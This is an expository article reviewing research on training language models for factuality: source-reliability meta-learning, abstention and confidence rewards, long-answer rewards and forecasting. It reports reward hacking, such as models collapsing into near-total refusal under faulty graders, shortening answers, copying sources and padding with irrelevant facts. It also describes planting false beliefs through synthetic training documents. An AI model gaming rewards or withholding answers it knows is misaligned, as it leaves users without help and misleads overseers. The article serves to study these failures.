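A model can learn to give some sources more weight than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up names, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements identifying these people and on questions and answers about them. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. The identification always fitted the answers elsewhere in the data (for example, that xyz was a queen) when it followed one string, and never when it followed the other.

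In a second round, the model read statements about new made-up names, with no questions to show which statements were right. It later answered questions about these names better if the statements about them had begun with the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent, and it was stronger in larger models. Nobody had told the model which string to trust, and trusting it did not lower the loss in the second round.

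The model also absorbed some of the unreliable statements, which made its answers in the first round slightly worse than if it had read no statement. When the researchers made the strings right only 95% of the time, the model relied more on the string than on whether the statement fitted the other data. A false statement from a trusted source then had more influence than a true one from a distrusted source. On one test, statements beginning with a new string had even more effect than those beginning with the trusted one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

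"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training data. If most texts about brains repeat the 10 percent myth, a site that repeats it helps predict those texts, while a site that debunks it does not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could appear to confirm one another. They used only artificial data, so the effect may be stronger or weaker in ordinary pre-training.

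### False documents with disclaimers

The most direct label would state that a document is false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested a small version of this by replacing the two strings with "is" and "is not". The model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who a made-up name referred to, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person lived. After reading that somebody is not Marie Curie, the model apparently still linked that person with facts about her.

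In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs. For each of 24 claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model used the wrong temperature in tasks such as writing software for an oven. For most claims, the belief survived a debate with another model and a warning that recent training had included something false.

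Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Marking the training documents as false weakened only beliefs in such egregious falsehoods. Disclaimers therefore seem to help least with plausible errors, which a model cannot recognise by itself.

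These models were trained on thousands of documents about a single claim, so a few labelled pages in a huge corpus might have a different effect. The results are still a reason to remove plausible and dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, wherever a good medical reference is available. The case for keeping false text is stronger for popular myths, which users will bring up anyway. The best way to compare the policies would be to train several models on the same corpus, with its false texts deleted, labelled or left alone, and test whether they can both avoid the errors and explain them.

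### How a reward changes a model

Several of the reward experiments described below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a close variant of it. For each question, the model writes several answers, choosing its words at random according to their probabilities. A grader gives each answer a reward. The procedure then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the others:

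advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Finally, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of every answer with a positive advantage more probable, and those of every answer with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the size of each adjustment and repeats the process with new questions.

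Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about Australia's capital. The table compares a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else with one that gives 0 for abstentions.

| Answer | Advantage if abstaining earns −1 | Advantage if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1.73 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| "Sydney" | −0.58 | −0.90 |

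In the first case, training makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does "Sydney", while in the second it makes "I don't know" slightly more likely. If the other three answers had all been "Canberra", abstaining would have scored below average under both rewards, so the model would have learned to answer.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that answers "Sydney" every time will therefore keep doing so, however heavily the grader penalises it. Rewards can only reinforce answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. The developer has to introduce a fact that the model never produces by putting it in the training text or letting the model look it up.

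### Rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. As with the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues, this scoring favours answering when the model is more than 50% sure. A second language model compared each answer with a stored reference answer, so the reward measured whether the answer as a whole agreed with that reference.

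They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let it consult retrieved documents.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Abstaining earns −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The reward that treated abstentions as errors produced the most correct answers, but the model almost stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward halved the number of wrong answers, and the model still gave more correct answers than before training.

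The model also abstained more often on questions it had not trained on. On Natural Questions, another factual test, wrong answers fell from 50.7% to 24.9% and correct ones rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. On MuSiQue, where each question takes several steps, wrong answers fell from 73.0% to 15.9%. Correct answers rose only from 12.5% to 15.0%, so the model still scored slightly lower than it would have by refusing every question. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

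Without documents to consult, the model's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across the four factual tests. Its correct answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%, so it did not learn more facts.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns −1, and abstaining earns *a*, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

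| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure success as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. If an abstention were worth half a point in the final score, the model trained with 0.5 would have come out ahead, at 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment shows that models respond to the threshold in the expected direction, but developers still have to decide which threshold users need.

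Some models exploited such rewards by refusing to answer almost every question. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model answered only 3.6% of questions incorrectly but almost none correctly. A faulty grader can teach a model to withhold facts it knows. Here, the check probably rejected correct answers because of their wording, which made answering look riskier than it was.

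Amatya and colleagues had a similar problem when they reproduced KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. These rewards set the threshold for answering at 67% confidence. Training collapsed into refusals when they used the published learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, or skipped the initial supervised training. The version that KnowRL's developers released declines most SimpleQA questions, and its reported score on that test rises largely because the score excludes refusals.

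*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent excess refusal in models that search the web. It sets a higher reward for abstaining on questions the model is unlikely to get right, then lowers that reward if the model starts to refuse more often than expected. In extreme cases, the reward for a refusal approaches −1. This should stop the model from collapsing into excessive refusal, but a reward that low also encourages guessing on questions the model can't answer.

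A fixed reward also trains a model for only one confidence threshold, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different ones. An earlier method, Reinforced Hesitation, trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains one model to follow whatever confidence target it receives. The trained models largely kept their general abilities, and their calibration was competitive with that of other methods. This approach uses the open rubric of Kalai and colleagues to train models as well as test them, and it lets the person who will bear the consequences of an error choose the threshold.

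### Rewards for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues' reward adds a Brier term for stated confidence to ordinary grading. They tested it by training Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs to read. For some questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs that contained the evidence, to give the model good reason to be unsure.

They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. If 60% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the error for that group is 0.3.

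| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the training task, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and reduced accuracy very little. On the other tests, a reward for correctness alone worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error. The stated confidence also became more useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On those tests, the model trained with the combined reward gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time, while the model trained only for correctness did no better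 than chance.

An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error on the training task from 0.37 to just 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. In a separate experiment with mathematics, a short stage of supervised training on examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further. But it lowered accuracy on other subjects from 47.8% before training to 43.8% afterwards, possibly because the model forgot some of what it knew.

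Wei and colleagues argue that even a perfectly calibrated model will produce false answers if it always has to answer. Whether this matters depends on how people use the answers. A user who reads "Sydney, 20% sure" knows the answer is probably wrong, but that warning is lost if the user copies the answer into a report without the percentage.

### Rewards for long answers

One way to reward a long answer, which makes many claims, is an all-or-nothing reward that gives credit only if a check against retrieved documents finds no errors. *Only Say What You Know* uses such a method as a baseline and describes its signal as sparse but robust. The reward in effect applies the veridicality thesis to the whole answer. Adding a claim can never raise the reward and may lose it, so the safest answer is a short one. The method counteracts this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original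 behaviour.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) shows how quickly models can learn to say less when this improves their reward. Its strict reward penalised unsupported content but not missing content, and in early runs answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The paper proposes a rubric that lists what an answer should contain, so that omissions also lose points.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues, counts supported claims directly. For an answer with T claims, F of them supported by web searches, the reward is

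reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three parts measure precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weight of the last two. Even the precision part slightly favours longer answers, since an answer with a single supported claim scores 0.5 and an answer with ten scores 0.91. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check each answer, so the researchers had to make a faster version, which takes less than five seconds.

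They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several combinations and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
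| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores, but the answers were the least popular. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, included a statement that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely solved this problem. Chen and colleagues chose a main model with no separate reward for detail.

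The main model's precision improved on all six tests, but every test required long factual answers and scored them with a version of the claim checker used for the reward. There was no human evaluation. Chen and colleagues also found that two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had precision 10 and 13 points lower than comparable models without such training. They suspect that rewards for mathematics and programming do not account for factual accuracy, so a model can get better at giving provably correct answers while becoming less truthful on other subjects.

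Models that answer from documents can take another shortcut by copying, because copied sentences agree perfectly with the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* reports that rewards for agreement with a source led models to reproduce its text, and that common defences only moved the problem elsewhere. Earlier work on search engines that write answers, cited in the same paper, found that answers with more precise citations contained more copied text and seemed less useful to readers.

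### Attempts to reproduce the gains

In October 2026 Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be factual, including KnowRL and the method of Chen and colleagues, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied each method to the same base model and ran the same tests, they found almost no significant improvement over the base model.

This is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues than it sounds, because the reproduction used a tenth of the training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The reward hardly rose during training, and precision on biographies increased from 35.8% to 36.9%. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might have given better results.

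The side effects are more informative. The table shows how the models did on 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA. Two of the other methods are FLAME, which trains a model to prefer answers with higher precision, and FAITH, which estimates what the model knows and includes the estimate in the prompt.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 18.1% |
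| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 21.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' reward | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 95.1% | 4.9% |

Chen and colleagues' reward made the model slightly more accurate but more than three times as likely to be wrong. This may be because a refusal contains no claims, so it receives no reward for precision, and no well-formed answer can receive less. Truth-only content has the same weakness. The reward cannot be the whole explanation, though, because on TruthfulQA the same model abstained more often than before and its accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Amatya and colleagues link that fall in accuracy to a change in the format of the answers.

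FLAME's model declined more questions, so it became more accurate on the ones it answered without getting more right overall. FAITH was supposed to reward suitable refusals, but the reproduced model never refused on SimpleQA. Its reward accepted any answer contained in the stored one, and the stored answers were short, so the model learned to reply in a word or so, even when asked for long answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have ranked FAITH above the untrained model.

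### Rewards from forecasts that later resolve

Forecasts avoid some of these problems because events determine the correct answer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 100,000 past yes-or-no questions, 90,000 of them synthetic. The models read news articles published before the prediction date and estimated how each question would resolve. On more recent questions, a combination of seven trained models had an average Brier penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The combination did significantly better than much larger models of the time and made a simulated profit of $52, a 10% return, on a prediction market.

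Questions about past events are convenient, but their outcomes may already be in the model's training data. *FutureWorld* (2026) prevents this by asking about events that have not happened yet. It stores each forecast with the steps that led to it, and must wait for the event before calculating the reward and updating the model. Forecasts improved over time with this training.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that training only on outcomes may also reinforce shortcuts, because it can reward a lucky guess and penalize a well-supported forecast that turns out wrong. Suppose there is a 70% chance of rain, and a model sometimes says 70% and sometimes 100%. The table shows the reward for each forecast, which is the negative of its Brier penalty.

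| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

A proper scoring rule guarantees that the honest forecast scores better on average, but the overconfident one scores better on seven days out of ten because its losses are rare and large. If the training procedure only subtracts the group average from each reward, the large losses count for more and the model learns to say 70%. If it also divides by the standard deviation, as in the GRPO formula above, then in a group with one forecast of each kind, the higher-scoring forecast always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1. The honest forecast then has an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training pushes the model towards claiming certainty.

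Larger groups do not remove the problem, because all the forecasts in a group depend on the same weather. The developer has to leave out the division, as Chen and colleagues did in their work on long answers. The developer can also use a rubric to grade the research behind a forecast, along with the outcome. A rubric provides feedback before the event happens and allows a lucky guess to be marked down, but whoever writes it has to know what good forecasting looks like.
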